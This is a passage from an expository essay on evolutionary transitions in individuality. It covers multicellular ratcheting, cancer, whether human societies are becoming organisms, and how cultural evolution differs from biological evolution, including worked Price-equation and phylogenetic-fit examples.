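Cells that have evolved to live in groups may have difficulty returning to life alone, even if group life no longer benefits them. In 2014 William Ratcliff, who had led the first snowflake experiment, and Eric Libby proposed that this is because some mutations help cells in a group but harm them outside it. As these mutations accumulate, they act like a ratchet, a wheel with a catch that lets it turn only one way.

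Suppose conditions change so that a cell would have 100 descendants in a group and 105 on its own. A mutation that made daughter cells separate would then spread. But suppose the cells had already acquired a mutation that makes them 10 percent more successful in a group and 20 percent less successful alone. A cell would now have 110 descendants if it stayed and 84 if it left. To do well alone, it would also have to reverse the earlier mutation, and the more such mutations there are, the less likely a cell is to reverse them all. Apoptosis in snowflake yeast could work this way. A slightly higher death rate helps a large cluster shed pieces, but it would only harm cells living alone.

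Experiments are consistent with this idea but don't prove it. Ratcliff and colleagues grew snowflake yeast for 35 transfers without selecting for settling, and no single-celled strain took over. The algae have remained multicellular for four years without predators. Both may have lacked a mutation that would return them to single cells. In the long-term experiment, Bozdag and colleagues had deleted *ACE2* completely at the start, which removed the easiest way for the yeast to become single-celled again.

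Other changes in the snowflakes were easy to reverse. Tong and colleagues took yeast that had evolved for 1,000 days and grew it on agar, which favours small clusters. Within 70 days, 22 of 40 populations had lost some of their extra DNA, and nine of these had returned to about the original amount. The team also found variants that were no longer large enough to see, and 24 of 25 had a different number of copies of at least one chromosome. These variants still formed microscopic clusters, so they had only partly reverted. Much of what the yeast had gained over 1,000 days still depended on selection favouring it.

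Some multicellular lineages have returned to single-celled life in nature. Baker's yeast and many other yeasts descend from multicellular fungi, and some single-celled cyanobacteria probably have multicellular ancestors. These ancestors had fairly simple bodies. No animal or land plant is known to have given rise to free-living single cells, as we would expect from ratcheting, since their cells have been specialising for hundreds of millions of years.

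A ratchet keeps cells from abandoning the group, but it also ties them to the group's fate. When the trilobites died out, so did all their cells, including germ lines that had lasted for billions of years, while their distant single-celled relatives were unaffected.

### What happened inside the cells

A free-living cell has to do everything for itself. *Paramecium*, a common pond microbe, swims with thousands of tiny hairs, sweeps food into a groove that works as a mouth, pumps out excess water and fires small darts when something attacks it. A cell in your liver does none of this. It sits in a warm fluid that brings it food and removes its waste, and other cells deal with attackers.

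The American palaeobiologist Daniel McShea predicted that cells in bodies would have become simpler as the body took over their work. In 2002 he counted the types of internal parts in cells and found significantly fewer in those of animals and land plants than in free-living eukaryotic cells. His explanation is that selection favours losing parts that are no longer useful, because building them takes resources. This resembles the loss of eyes in cavefish and of genes in *Buchnera*.

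McShea compared living species, but today's single-celled organisms are not the ancestors of animals, and some may have become more complex since the lineages separated. He also counted types of parts, which leaves out other kinds of complexity. A nerve cell can have thousands of connections, and almost every body cell carries the genes for building all the other types. Even so, the red blood cells of mammals are an extreme example of the trend. They lose their nucleus and mitochondria as they mature, which leaves more room for the protein that carries oxygen. They can't divide or repair themselves properly, and in humans they last about four months.

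Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, see the same pattern in other transitions. Mitochondria came to depend on genes in the nucleus, and social insects evolved specialised castes with smaller brains. They suggest another reason for the pattern, that "simpler units are more easily controlled". A capable part may be more useful, but it also has more ways to pursue its own reproduction at the expense of the whole. We can't tell from McShea's comparison how much of the simplification came from economy and how much from control. The difference would matter to anyone hoping to become part of a larger whole, because economy removes abilities that have become useless, while control could also remove useful ones. This doesn't settle whether a simpler part is worse off, a question that probably has no answer for a red blood cell.

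Bodies also kill some of their own cells as part of normal development and upkeep. Human fingers separate in the womb because the cells between them die. The developing brain produces too many nerve cells, and many that fail to form the right connections die. In adults, hundreds of billions of cells die every day and new ones replace most of them. This sort of sacrifice predates bodies. Koonin points out that bacteria and archaea have many dedicated mechanisms for killing themselves when a virus infects them, which can keep the virus from spreading to their neighbours. He thinks only selection above the level of the single cell can explain this.

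### Cancer

Cells in a body still meet the conditions for natural selection. They acquire mutations as they divide and pass these on to their daughter cells, and some mutations make a cell divide faster or survive longer. Cells with these mutations become more common, even if this harms the body. The result is usually called cancer. Like the *Pseudomonas* that make no glue, cancer cells are cheats. They keep growing despite signals to stop, fail to self-destruct when damaged, and take space and nutrients from their neighbours.

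Clonality reduces this conflict but can't remove it, because new mutations soon make the cells differ. Animals have several defences. Cells can detect damage to their DNA and stop dividing or kill themselves, and the immune system destroys some of the cells that don't. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues add that cells build a surrounding framework, the extracellular matrix, which helps to suppress harmful mutants and remove damaged cells. Most animals also start each generation from a single fertilised egg, so a tumour in a parent's lung can't pass to the next generation, and the child's cells begin as near-perfect clones.

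A cancer usually dies with the body it kills, but a few survive by spreading from one animal to another. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* describes these tumours in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish such as clams. The dog tumour has outlived the animal in which it began by thousands of years, and its cells still accumulate mutations and evolve by natural selection. These tumours are the closest that animal cells are known to have come to regaining their independence, though they are parasites and still need an animal to live in.

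Cancer also shows that a transition is never complete. After more than half a billion years of selection on whole animals, bodies still have to stop their own cells from multiplying out of control, and they sometimes fail.

### People are not clones

Several features of multicellularity don't require clones. Unrelated partners can stay together, divide up work and become unable to live apart, as aphids and their *Buchnera* bacteria have done. Ratcheting requires only changes that help a partner inside the association and harm it outside. *Buchnera* also became much simpler, so simplification doesn't seem to require relatedness either. People could in principle come to depend on a larger whole in all these ways. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that human culture has not yet produced discrete superorganisms, because people still move freely between overlapping groups.

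Relatedness matters most for whether cells will die or remain sterile for the good of the whole. Two people picked at random from a population have a relatedness of about 0, full siblings have one half, and only identical twins have 1. Hamilton's rule therefore gives no reason to expect natural selection to make people die or remain sterile for a society of strangers, as cells do for a body, or to expect such a society to be as free of conflict as a body. If a larger whole needed some of its people to give up having children, it would have to persuade, reward or force them.

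People would also lose more than cells do, at least in evolutionary terms, if they copied the arrangement inside a body. A liver cell has no lasting line of descent, but its genes pass to the next generation whenever its owner has a child. Someone who stayed childless for the sake of a million strangers would have no comparable way to pass on their genes, however well the strangers did.

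## Human society as an organism

Writers have compared societies to living bodies since ancient Greece, even though people in a society, unlike a body's cells, are not clones. Plato matched the classes of his ideal city to the faculties of the mind. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes described the state as an artificial man, with magistrates for joints and sovereignty for a soul. Since the mid-1990s, several scientists have asked more literally whether humanity is going through a major evolutionary transition like the one that produced bodies. Agüera y Arcas assumes that it is, counting farming, cities and industry among the transitions.

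### From Spencer to the global brain

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer, in *The Social Organism* (1860), listed four ways in which societies resemble organisms. Both start small and grow, both become more complex, their parts come to depend on one another, and the whole outlives the parts. Spencer stressed that nobody had planned this. Lancashire made cotton and Staffordshire made pottery because people there were trying to earn a living, and together such people supplied the whole country.

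He also listed four differences. Societies have no fixed shape, their members are physically separate, and the members can move around. Spencer thought these mattered little. A trader may travel, for instance, but someone else minds the shop and the town stays where it is. He took the fourth difference more seriously. In an animal only the nervous system feels, so it is right for the other parts to serve it. In a society every member feels and the whole does not, since it has no "corporate consciousness". Spencer concluded that the state exists for its citizens, and that nobody may sacrifice their welfare to its supposed benefit. (He weakened his own point by asserting that labourers feel less than educated people.)

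Spencer's friend, the biologist T. H. Huxley, drew the opposite lesson in 1871. The brain controls the muscles, so if society really resembled a body, the comparison would favour strong government. Spencer's conclusion depended on where feeling is located, and the resemblances between societies and organisms didn't support it.

Later writers extended the idea to humanity as a whole. The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin predicted in *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955) that human minds would converge on a final unity, which he called the Omega Point and identified with God. He insisted that people would become more fully themselves in this union instead of losing their individuality.

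Valentin Turchin, a Soviet physicist and computer scientist, proposed in *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977) that evolution advances by metasystem transitions, in which several previously separate systems come under a new level of control. On his account, human thought arose as control over how mental associations form, and culture as control over thought. He expected people to become much more closely integrated, perhaps by physically linking their nervous systems, and saw preserving individual freedom as the main difficulty.

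In *Nonzero* (2000), the American journalist Robert Wright used game theory to explain why societies grow. Two people who trade can both gain, whereas in a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss. Wright argued that new technology keeps creating opportunities for mutual gain, which draws people into ever larger societies and eventually towards some form of world government. Individuals would take part because it benefited them. In a 2007 paper on the "global superorganism", the Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen described computer networks as its developing nervous system. He considered the fear that the superorganism would be totalitarian, but predicted that it would increase freedom and diversity.

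These forecasts are mostly optimistic about the individual, but the earlier transitions give them little support. Cells in bodies and bacteria inside insects mostly lost abilities, and many can no longer reproduce on their own. Wright bases his optimism on the logic of bargaining, and Teilhard bases his on theology. Either might be right, but the origin of animals is not a precedent for greater personal freedom.

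### Colonies, states and firms

In 2015 the biologist Stuart West and three colleagues divided a major transition into two steps. Individuals first form a cooperative group, and the group then becomes so well integrated that it counts as an individual itself. The signs are cooperation, division of labour, communication, very little conflict within the group, and mutual dependence, meaning that members can no longer reproduce outside the group.

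| | Honeybee colony | State | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Workers raise the queen's young | Strangers pay taxes and fight in the same army | Staff work together for pay |
| Division of labour | The queen lays eggs; workers do nearly everything else | Thousands of occupations, but no breeding caste | Many jobs, but no breeding caste |
| Communication | Dances and scents | Language, writing and telecommunications | The same |
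| Mutual dependence | Neither a queen nor a worker can found a colony alone | Strong for survival, weak for reproduction | Weak, since staff can leave |
| Conflict within the group | Low; workers destroy most eggs that other workers lay | Anything from petty crime to civil war | Disputes over pay, promotion and control |

Honeybees meet all five criteria. States and firms clearly meet two, cooperation and communication. Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues (2023) add in *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality* that people get food together, pool risks and help raise one another's children. Language also carries far more information than a bee's dance. But people can use it to trade and make friends with outsiders, so it doesn't necessarily bind them to one group.

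Division of labour is harder to judge. Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, estimates that Stone Age societies had two to four distinct roles, the first Mesopotamian cities more than ten, ancient Egypt more than 60, and the Roman Empire several hundred. A current American list has 5,412. By this measure human societies are highly specialised, but people can change jobs. McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, observes that a fireman occasionally becomes a piano player, whereas a liver cell never turns into a nerve cell. Hut (2017), in *Evolution of Parts and Wholes in Life-Like Entities*, notes that one person can also fill several roles at once, such as parent, neighbour, colleague and member of several clubs, and that the available roles now change within a single lifetime.

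Human societies also lack specialised reproduction, which was the first specialisation to appear in the other transitions. Carmel finds that cells and insects separated reproduction from other work while their groups still numbered in the hundreds, and that other specialisations came much later. Humans number in the billions and have thousands of occupations, but no reproductive caste. Women spend more of their lives than men bearing and raising children, but unlike a termite queen, they can also do most other jobs. McShea describes a study by Carl Simpson of thousands of social and colonial species, in which complex division of labour strongly tended to go with specialised reproduction. Corals have neither, while bryozoans, tiny animals that live in colonies, have both. Humans are so unusual in having one without the other that our division of labour probably arose in a different way.

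Carmel and McShea seem to contradict each other on dependence. Carmel argues that since the first cities, no small group of citizens has had all the skills needed to survive and reproduce in isolation from other societies. McShea, replying to the general idea of society as an organism, says that a human body can survive alone in the wild, which none of our cells can do. Both could be right, since Carmel is describing skills and McShea physiology. But even if people always need some society, they don't need a particular one. Unlike a worker bee, which can't become the queen of another hive it drifts into, a migrant can start a family in a new country.

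Firms have something like offspring, because former employees sometimes start similar companies. Firms also far outnumber states and collapse more often, so selection among them could be stronger. But their staff reproduce independently of the firm, so a firm fails the strict test even more clearly than a state does.

### Finished or stalled

In March 2023 *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B* devoted an issue to whether humans have undergone a transition of this kind. In their introduction, *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) describe views ranging from the claim that a transition occurred two million years ago to the claim that none has ever begun. They put McShea's sceptical article last to emphasise how speculative the subject still is.

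Some researchers think humans have already made a transition through language or institutions. Daniel Dor argues that apes can imitate one another but only people can instruct others in what to imagine. A hunter can describe a valley that nobody else has visited, and the group can plan a hunt there. Others emphasise institutions. *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, a 2021 review by the economist Timothy Waring and the ecologist Zachary Wood, describes a proposal by Simon Powers and colleagues that institutions made large societies possible by making cooperation worthwhile for each member. For example, a fine for overfishing can give villagers a reason to leave some fish for others.

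The narrow definition of a transition excludes language, and Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, likewise separates new ways of transmitting information from new units of selection. The argument from institutions has a similar problem. If people cooperate because they benefit from it, they still have interests of their own, whereas a liver cell needs no incentive to cooperate.

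A stronger version of the claim relies on selection between groups. According to Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, our ancestors suppressed differences in reproductive success within their groups, so competition between groups became the main evolutionary force. If this happened, it would be a real transition. In *Ultrasociality without group selection*, Krasnow (2016) argues that individual advantage is enough to explain human social psychology, which seems well designed to capture the gains from cooperation when they are available. Krasnow adds that much of this psychology is older than farming, which some economists regard as the decisive step.

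The biologist Stephen Stearns (2007), in *Are we stalled part way through a major evolutionary transition*, suggested that humans had begun a transition but not completed it. His best evidence is that people cooperate in large groups yet still reproduce individually. Migration and trade may explain why they went no further. Selection between groups works only if the groups differ, and migration makes them genetically more alike. Suppose that 80 percent of people in one village and 20 percent in another carry a variant that makes them more cooperative. If a tenth of each village moves to the other in every generation, the difference falls from 60 percentage points to 48 after one generation and to about 6 after ten. Trade also weakens selection between groups by making each village depend on the other's success.

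This is a good explanation of why human groups did not evolve genetically into organisms. The word "stalled" is less helpful, since evolution has no inevitable next step. The explanation also leaves out culture. Migrants bring their genes with them, but they or their children can adopt the local language and customs, so two villages can remain culturally distinct long after they become genetically similar.

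### Culture as the driver

Waring and Wood build their own theory on this difference. They propose that culture is replacing genes as our main system of inheritance, and that this is shifting individuality from the person to the group. They set out the theory in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, an early version of a paper that appeared in *BioScience* in 2025.

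They first argue that culture adapts faster. They use a version of the breeder's equation, which estimates how quickly selection changes a trait:

change per year = *h*² × *S* / *G*

Here *h*² is the share of the variation in the trait that is inherited, *S* is how far those who pass it on differ from the average, and *G* is the number of years between generations. Suppose the parents of the next generation can dive 2 metres deeper than average. If *h*² is 0.5 and a generation takes 25 years, average diving depth increases by 4 centimetres a year. Now suppose people instead learn to dive by copying those who go 2 metres deeper than average. Even if *h*² is only 0.3, a cultural "generation" of one year gives an increase of 60 centimetres a year. Real cultural inheritance is harder to measure, but the difference in generation time is often very large.

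The theory has three stages. First, people evolve genes that make them better at learning from others. Then genes and culture evolve together, as when dairy farming spread alongside adults' ability to digest milk. In the third stage, culture solves problems before genetic evolution can. Caesarean sections save mothers and babies who would once have died, so natural selection no longer removes the genes that made those births dangerous. Waring and Wood think humans have recently entered this stage but are far from completing the transition. They acknowledge that genes still play an overwhelmingly large role in shaping human traits.

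A faster system of inheritance isn't enough to turn a group into an individual, so Waring and Wood add that culture is more a property of groups than genes are. They also say that the most important cultural adaptations, such as sanitation and hospitals, need a whole society to run them. In the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, Waring asks whether your genes or the country where you live matters more to how your life turns out.

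They propose to track this shift by measuring the share of the variation in people's reproductive success that comes from differences between groups. If the total variance in the number of surviving children is 4, and differences between countries account for 1 of it, the measure is 0.25. It approaches 1 as a person's reproductive success comes to depend almost entirely on their group.

A high score wouldn't show that countries had become organisms. If rabbits lived on two islands, one with plenty of rain and one with hardly any, most of the variation in their reproductive success might come from which island they lived on, but neither population would be an organism. Waring and Wood could fairly answer that human groups accumulate useful practices, whereas the rabbits don't cause the rain. They would then need to show that selection among whole groups built up those practices, because people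 might have invented them or copied them from their neighbours.

### Societies and bands as organisms

Carmel suggests that whole societies may be primitive organisms. He traces the largest political unit over the past 12,000 years, from settlements of 100 to 200 people in the Levant, through Uruk (about 40,000 at its peak) and the first Persian empire (17 to 35 million), to China, which passed a billion in 1982. Societies also became more specialised and, in his view, harder to leave. He takes their frequent collapses as a sign that the transition to an organism has only just begun, since the first organisms were presumably also fragile.

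The growth is real, but Carmel's method makes the trend look smoother than it was. He records each new high and leaves out declines, so the fall of an empire doesn't appear. He also admits that each of his measures could rise without a transition.

Carmel makes several testable predictions. As societies become more integrated, they should meet more of their members' basic needs and control those members more tightly. Disputes between individuals and society should increasingly end in society's favour. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, objects that complexity doesn't have to bring control. He cites the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow, who point to early cities in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine that seem to have had little rule from above.

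Claes Andersson and Tamás Czárán look for the organism at a much smaller scale and much earlier. They propose that a community of early humans and its culture together formed a unit they call a "sociont", which may have appeared more than 500,000 years ago, and possibly as early as two million years ago. They compare it to a protocell. When a community grew and split, both halves kept its ways of making tools and finding food, so the unit had something like offspring. This is the most promising proposal about reproduction, because small communities do split.

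Its weakness is that the unit has no clear boundary. Nejad Kourki argues that a band of foragers is too open, because people and ideas constantly move in and out, and that the people who share a language and customs are too loose a group to act as one. It is also unclear whether the sociont is the people or their way of life. Dinah Davison and Richard Michod treat sets of traditions as the individuals. Hunting large animals, for example, requires traditions for making tools, killing prey and butchering it, and each is of little use without the others. Nejad Kourki replies that traditions are more like an organism's traits than like organisms. Even if Davison and Michod are right, people can take little reassurance from their theory, because the individual that survives would be a set of traditions rather than the people who practise them.

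### The case against a human transition

McShea doubts that human societies are well-defined enough to become individuals. He defines an entity as a set of parts that are better connected to one another than to anything outside. The cells of a body fit this definition well, but a person may belong to a family, a tennis club, a university department and a country, each with different members. McShea compares these overlapping groups to a box of chocolates that have begun to melt together.

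His most important objection concerns how selection works on societies. He distinguishes three ways in which something can succeed under selection:

- by reproducing, as when one kind of rabbit leaves more young than another;
- by growing, as when one clump of grass spreads over a field;
- by persisting, as when a dormant microbe outlasts its competitors.

Complex adaptations come almost entirely from reproduction, because a thousand offspring can test a thousand slightly different designs at once, while a single growing clump can accumulate improvements only slowly. Societies do sometimes reproduce. Spencer compared a tribe that splits when it outgrows its land to a hydra, a small freshwater animal that buds off copies of itself. But McShea thinks most societies mainly spread or endure, without leaving daughter societies. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, whom Nejad Kourki quotes, adds that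 forager communities competed with few others and lasted a long time, which would make selection among them slow. He doesn't count population growth as reproduction, because a large tree isn't fitter merely for having more cells.

McShea also looks for signs that people have become simpler, as cells did in bodies, and finds little evidence. People have lost nothing comparable to the nucleus, which human red blood cells lack. Human brains probably shrank somewhat over the past few thousand years, but nobody knows whether we lost any abilities as a result.

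The main weakness of this case is that McShea has hardly any measurements, and he repeatedly calls his judgements impressionistic. Nobody has mapped enough human connections to compare a nation with a body, or counted how often past societies reproduced. McShea also allows that humans may have become part of higher-level individuals by a completely different route, in which case the usual signs might be missing.

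### Whether it is the same process

Most of these researchers agree that people depend on their societies, still have their own children, and can often change groups. Much of their disagreement is about whether the development of such societies can be classed with the origin of bodies. Carmel thinks it can. Following the biologist Eva Jablonka, he argues that societies can become more complex when their members change how they behave, without anyone having to die out or give up reproduction. Nejad Kourki thinks this removes the theory's explanation of how groups come to work well. Groups that reproduce can accumulate adaptations by natural selection, but we need another explanation for groups that don't.

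The continuity premise depends on this dispute. Selection favours animals whose bodies keep their cells working, because animals whose bodies don't leave fewer young. If states rarely reproduce, selection has had little opportunity to produce states that maintain their citizens as bodies maintain cells. Many states do protect their citizens, but voters, laws and the need for workers and soldiers explain this better than descent from earlier protective states.

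On present evidence, human societies therefore give the continuity premise only weak support. This is not necessarily bad for people, who could go on living as independent organisms among states, firms and whatever else they create. They might have more to fear if the premise were true, since Waring and Wood expect that groups in a completed transition would control individual reproduction, much as a body restricts reproduction to its germ line.

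## Cultural evolution and how it differs from biological evolution

Societies rarely leave offspring, but people constantly copy songs, words, recipes and beliefs from one another. Culture could therefore evolve by natural selection even if no society is an organism. Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that languages and species had formed in "curiously parallel" ways.

Some earlier forms of life lasted because much else depended on them, and others because nothing drove them out of the places where they lived. The continuity premise supports the incorporation argument only if culture also tends to keep its older forms, and for similar reasons.

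### The case for Darwinian culture

Mesoudi, Whiten and Laland (2005), in *Towards a unified science of cultural evolution*, define culture as information that people acquire from others, for example by teaching or imitation, and that can affect what they do. They argue that culture meets all three conditions for natural selection. It varies, for example across some 6,800 languages and the 4.7 million patents that the United States has issued since 1790. Some variants do better than others because ideas compete for attention and memory, and archaeologists can trace how one kind of artefact became common as a rival kind became rare. People also inherit culture, as studies of how skills pass down in traditional societies confirm.

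Mesoudi and colleagues also find in culture several patterns that Darwin described in living things. Cultural traits die out, accumulate small modifications and lose their functions. They converge too, as when teddy bears and cartoon characters separately came to look more like babies.

Natural selection doesn't require genes. Darwin knew nothing about them, and Mesoudi (2011), in *Cultural Evolution*, reduces the argument of *On the Origin of Species* to variation, competition and inheritance. This is a good reply to critics who object that ideas are nothing like genes and conclude that selection can't act on culture at all. But it leaves open how much cultural change is due to selection. It also doesn't support the premise that earlier forms persist, because a process that wiped out every old variant within a generation could meet the same three conditions.

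### Foresight and acquired improvements

Mutations arise regardless of what an organism needs, whereas people often change things on purpose. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, give the example of fishermen, who can imagine how a hook of a different size would work on the local fish before making one. *A unified science of cultural evolution should incorporate choice* (2006), a commentary on Mesoudi and colleagues, suggests that conscious choice may be what sets cultural evolution apart.

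The better people understand what they are doing, the more foresight matters and the less selection does. *SFI Cultural Evolution Workshop*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's summary of a 2014 meeting, describes a disagreement about how much people understand. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, who built much of the modern theory, think that individuals understand complex tools rather poorly. If so, good designs must come mostly from many people copying the better versions and passing on small improvements. Another philosopher, Kim Sterelny, suspects that people often understand more, since craftsmen teach apprentices deliberately.

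People can also pass on improvements they make during their lives. A blacksmith's children aren't born with the muscles their parent developed at the forge, but they can learn a better way of hardening steel that their parent worked out there. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought living things evolved in roughly this way, by changing in response to their needs and passing the changes on. He was wrong about animals, but his theory is a fairly good description of how people improve skills and pass them on.

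### The Price equation

An equation that George Price, an American population geneticist, published in 1970 separates selection from changes that people make as they learn. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, applies it to culture in this form:

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

Here *z* is the value of some trait in one generation, such as the quality of a design, and *w* is the number of learners who take it up. A bar means an average. The left side is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next, multiplied by the average number of learners. The first term on the right, selection, is positive if people with higher values of the trait attract more learners, and zero if the two are unrelated. The second term, transmission, is the average difference between learners and the people they learned from, weighted by each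 person's number of learners.

Suppose half the potters in a town use a kiln design worth 10 and the other half use one worth 20, so the average is 15. Each potter has one apprentice, who copies the potter's design and improves it by 5. The apprentices' kilns are worth 15 and 25, so the average rises to 20. Since every potter has the same number of apprentices, the selection term is 0 and transmission accounts for the whole rise.

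Selection could have produced the same average. Suppose instead that the potters with better kilns have two apprentices each, the others have none, and the apprentices improve nothing. The covariance is 5, which is the average of *w* × *z* (20) minus the product of the two averages (1 × 15).

| | Every apprentice improves the design | Only the better design attracts apprentices |
|---|---|---|
| Designs at the start | 10 and 20 | 10 and 20 |
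| Apprentices per potter | 1 and 1 | 0 and 2 |
| Selection term | 0 | 5 |
| Transmission term | 5 | 0 |
| Designs at the end | 15 and 25 | 20 |
| Average at the end | 20 | 20 |

Under selection, one of the older kiln designs disappears and the other survives unchanged. When every apprentice makes improvements, both designs have descendants, but nobody in the new generation uses either original.

In genetics the transmission term is usually close to zero, because cells copy DNA in the same way whatever it codes for. So if a population of animals becomes steadily more streamlined, biologists can be fairly confident that selection is responsible. Nettle shows with a simulation that this inference fails for culture. He modelled 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each learner taking songs from five singers in the previous generation. In one version, singers with simple songs attracted more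 learners, who copied them accurately on average. In another, learners chose their teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more predictable. In a third, singers with complicated songs had more prestige and attracted more learners, but the learners' simplifications outweighed this. Songs became simpler in all three versions, and the graphs look almost identical, even though selection in the third favoured complicated songs.

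Experiments provide evidence that transmission alone can change culture substantially. In a typical study, one person hears a story or a rhythm and reproduces it for the next person, who does the same for a third, and so on. Everyone has exactly one successor, so there is no selection. Even so, regular grammar and rhythms found in music around the world emerge within a few steps. Nettle suspects that transmission may generally shape culture more than selection does, but these experiments can't establish that because they exclude selection. He also cites a study of stories that measured both processes and found that both favoured disgusting content.

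The equation is true by definition, so it can divide up a past change but can't predict the next one. *Price's equation made clear* explains that the transmission term is everything that isn't selection, which could include anything from forgetting to a brilliant idea. Using the equation also requires someone to count who learned from whom. Nettle observes in *Hanging on to the Edges* that these ideas have been around for about forty years, yet social science journals are not full of calculations of cultural fitness.

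### Learning from anyone

An animal gets nearly all its genes from its parents and can't replace them later. People learn from friends, teachers, strangers and authors who died centuries ago, and they often change their minds. A habit can therefore spread even if it leaves people with fewer children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* discusses the fall in Italian family size from about five children to two. Natural selection is unlikely to have favoured smaller families, but they could become more common because people learned the habit from peers and elders.

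Influence can also run in both directions. Nettle imagines two colleagues who develop a theory by sending drafts and objections back and forth. Each changes the other's mind several times, so neither is the ancestor of the other's view. Even when influence runs one way, it may have too many sources to trace. A songwriter may draw on hundreds of songs, a few films and the noise of a train. Nettle quotes Godfrey-Smith's remark that if there are too many parents, there are no parents at all. Without clear parents, nobody can count offspring, so the word "fitness" loses its meaning.

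Some parts of culture don't have this problem. Children learn the sounds of their first language early, without debating them, and rarely change them much afterwards. Nettle also considers treating each performance of a song, instead of each singer, as the individual. Earlier performances can then influence later ones, but not the reverse. But in that case the songs are what evolves, and people are only their environment.

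### Joining branches

Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Bully for Brontosaurus* (1991) that species stay separate once they have split, while cultures constantly borrow from one another. A branching tree is therefore a good model of biological evolution but a poor one of cultural evolution.

Gould overstated the contrast between culture and biology, because biological lineages also join. The complex cell came from a merger, microbes often trade genes, and many people carry Neanderthal DNA. Agüera y Arcas, who believes that merger drives evolution, could even cite cultural borrowing as support for his view. The question is how much more joining there is in culture than in biology.

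Collard, Shennan and Tehrani (2006), in *Branching, blending, and the evolution of cultural similarities*, tried to measure this. They collected 21 cultural data sets, including Neolithic pottery, Turkmen weaving, early Christian beliefs and puberty rites from the Oregon coast. They compared these with 21 biological ones, which covered the DNA, anatomy or behaviour of groups such as lizards, seals and bees. For each set, a computer found the branching tree that needed the fewest changes to explain which groups shared which traits. Collard and colleagues then calculated how well the tree fitted, using the retention index:

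(*G* − *S*) / (*G* − *M*)

*S* is the number of changes that the best tree needs, *M* is the smallest number that any tree could need, and *G* is the number needed if all the groups were equally related. For example, if *G* is 100, *M* is 20 and *S* is 52, the index is (100 − 52) / (100 − 20), or 0.60. A perfect fit scores 1. The score falls when the same trait appears on separate branches, because it arose twice or because one group borrowed it from another.

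The cultural data sets averaged 0.59 and the biological ones 0.61. Individual scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.78 for culture and from 0.35 to 0.94 for biology, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.90). Collard and colleagues concluded that the cultural data were no less tree-like than the biological data, and that researchers should find out case by case whether branching or blending dominates. Turkmen carpet designs, for instance, mostly followed lines of descent, while Californian basketry depended more on who lived nearby.

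This is good evidence against the claim that borrowing always swamps descent in culture, but much weaker evidence that culture and life evolve in the same way. Two sets of data can have the same score for different reasons. A lizard's DNA may fit a tree badly because the same mutation occurred twice, while a basket may fit badly because the weaver copied a neighbour. The biological average also combines ten sets of DNA data, which average only 0.51, with eleven sets on anatomy and behaviour, which average 0.69. The cultural average falls between the two. In *Are phylogenetic patterns the same in anthropology and biology?*, Morrison compared cultural and biological data directly and found that cultural data fit trees about as well as genetic data do, but worse than data on organisms' visible traits. Morrison concluded that borrowing has been important and that a network would be a better model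 than a tree. None of Collard's sets covers industrial technology, so the result can't be extended to engines or software without further evidence.

Descent can still be traced despite a fair amount of borrowing. *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution* (Evans, Greenhill and colleagues, 2021) describes simulations in which groups swapped traits at a known rate. Tree-building software could still recover something close to the true tree when about 15 percent of the traits crossed between branches every 1,000 years. Trees built from basic vocabulary agree particularly well with other evidence. One for 400 languages of island Southeast Asia and the Pacific matches the archaeology and genetics, which point to an origin in Taiwan about 5,000 years ago. With more borrowing, tree-building fails. In a family tree of football, for example, the Canadian game looks closest to the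 American varieties, although it descends from rugby union.

### Rebuilding instead of copying

Claidière and colleagues argue that people often rebuild what they learn from scraps of evidence and what they already know. In their example, a student taking notes in a lecture will probably correct a spelling mistake that a copying machine would reproduce. The anthropologist Dan Sperber, one of the three researchers, has defended this view since the 1980s. A child can imitate the sound of the word "dog" but can't observe its meaning, so the child has to work out that it covers terriers and poodles but not cats. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, similarly argues that people pass on traditions mainly through communication, argument and a sense of whom to trust, and less through imitation.

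Traditions would soon disappear if each person rebuilt them differently. Claidière and colleagues think they last because people tend to make similar changes, which pull different versions towards the same result, which they call an attractor. Children learning the word "red" see different samples, but their colour vision is much the same, so they settle on nearly the same typical red. Vision constrains the meanings of words like "indigo" less, and those meanings vary more.

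Claidière and colleagues also give a numerical example, in which nearly all English speakers at first pronounce "data", a word borrowed from Latin, as "dar-ta". Suppose that each use of either pronunciation leads to five later uses of the same one. Each "dar-ta" also leads to four uses of "day-ta", which fits English better, but every ten uses of "day-ta" lead to only one of "dar-ta". Even if "day-ta" starts out at one use in a thousand, it accounts for 86 percent of uses after 40 rounds. Both pronunciations produce their own kind at the same rate, but "day-ta" becomes more common because speakers keep converting "dar-ta" into it. "Dar-ta" remains at 14 percent because a few convert back.

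In *Culture without copying or selection*, Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021) go further and argue that this kind of convergence can produce and maintain culture by itself. But the two accounts don't have to conflict. Godfrey-Smith points out that even if people rebuild each item in their own heads, a population might still pass on good versions more often than bad ones. Claidière and colleagues treat selection as a special case of attraction. They also concede that calling something an attractor only describes where a tradition is heading. Explaining why it heads there requires finding the cause, such as colour vision.

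### Power and institutions

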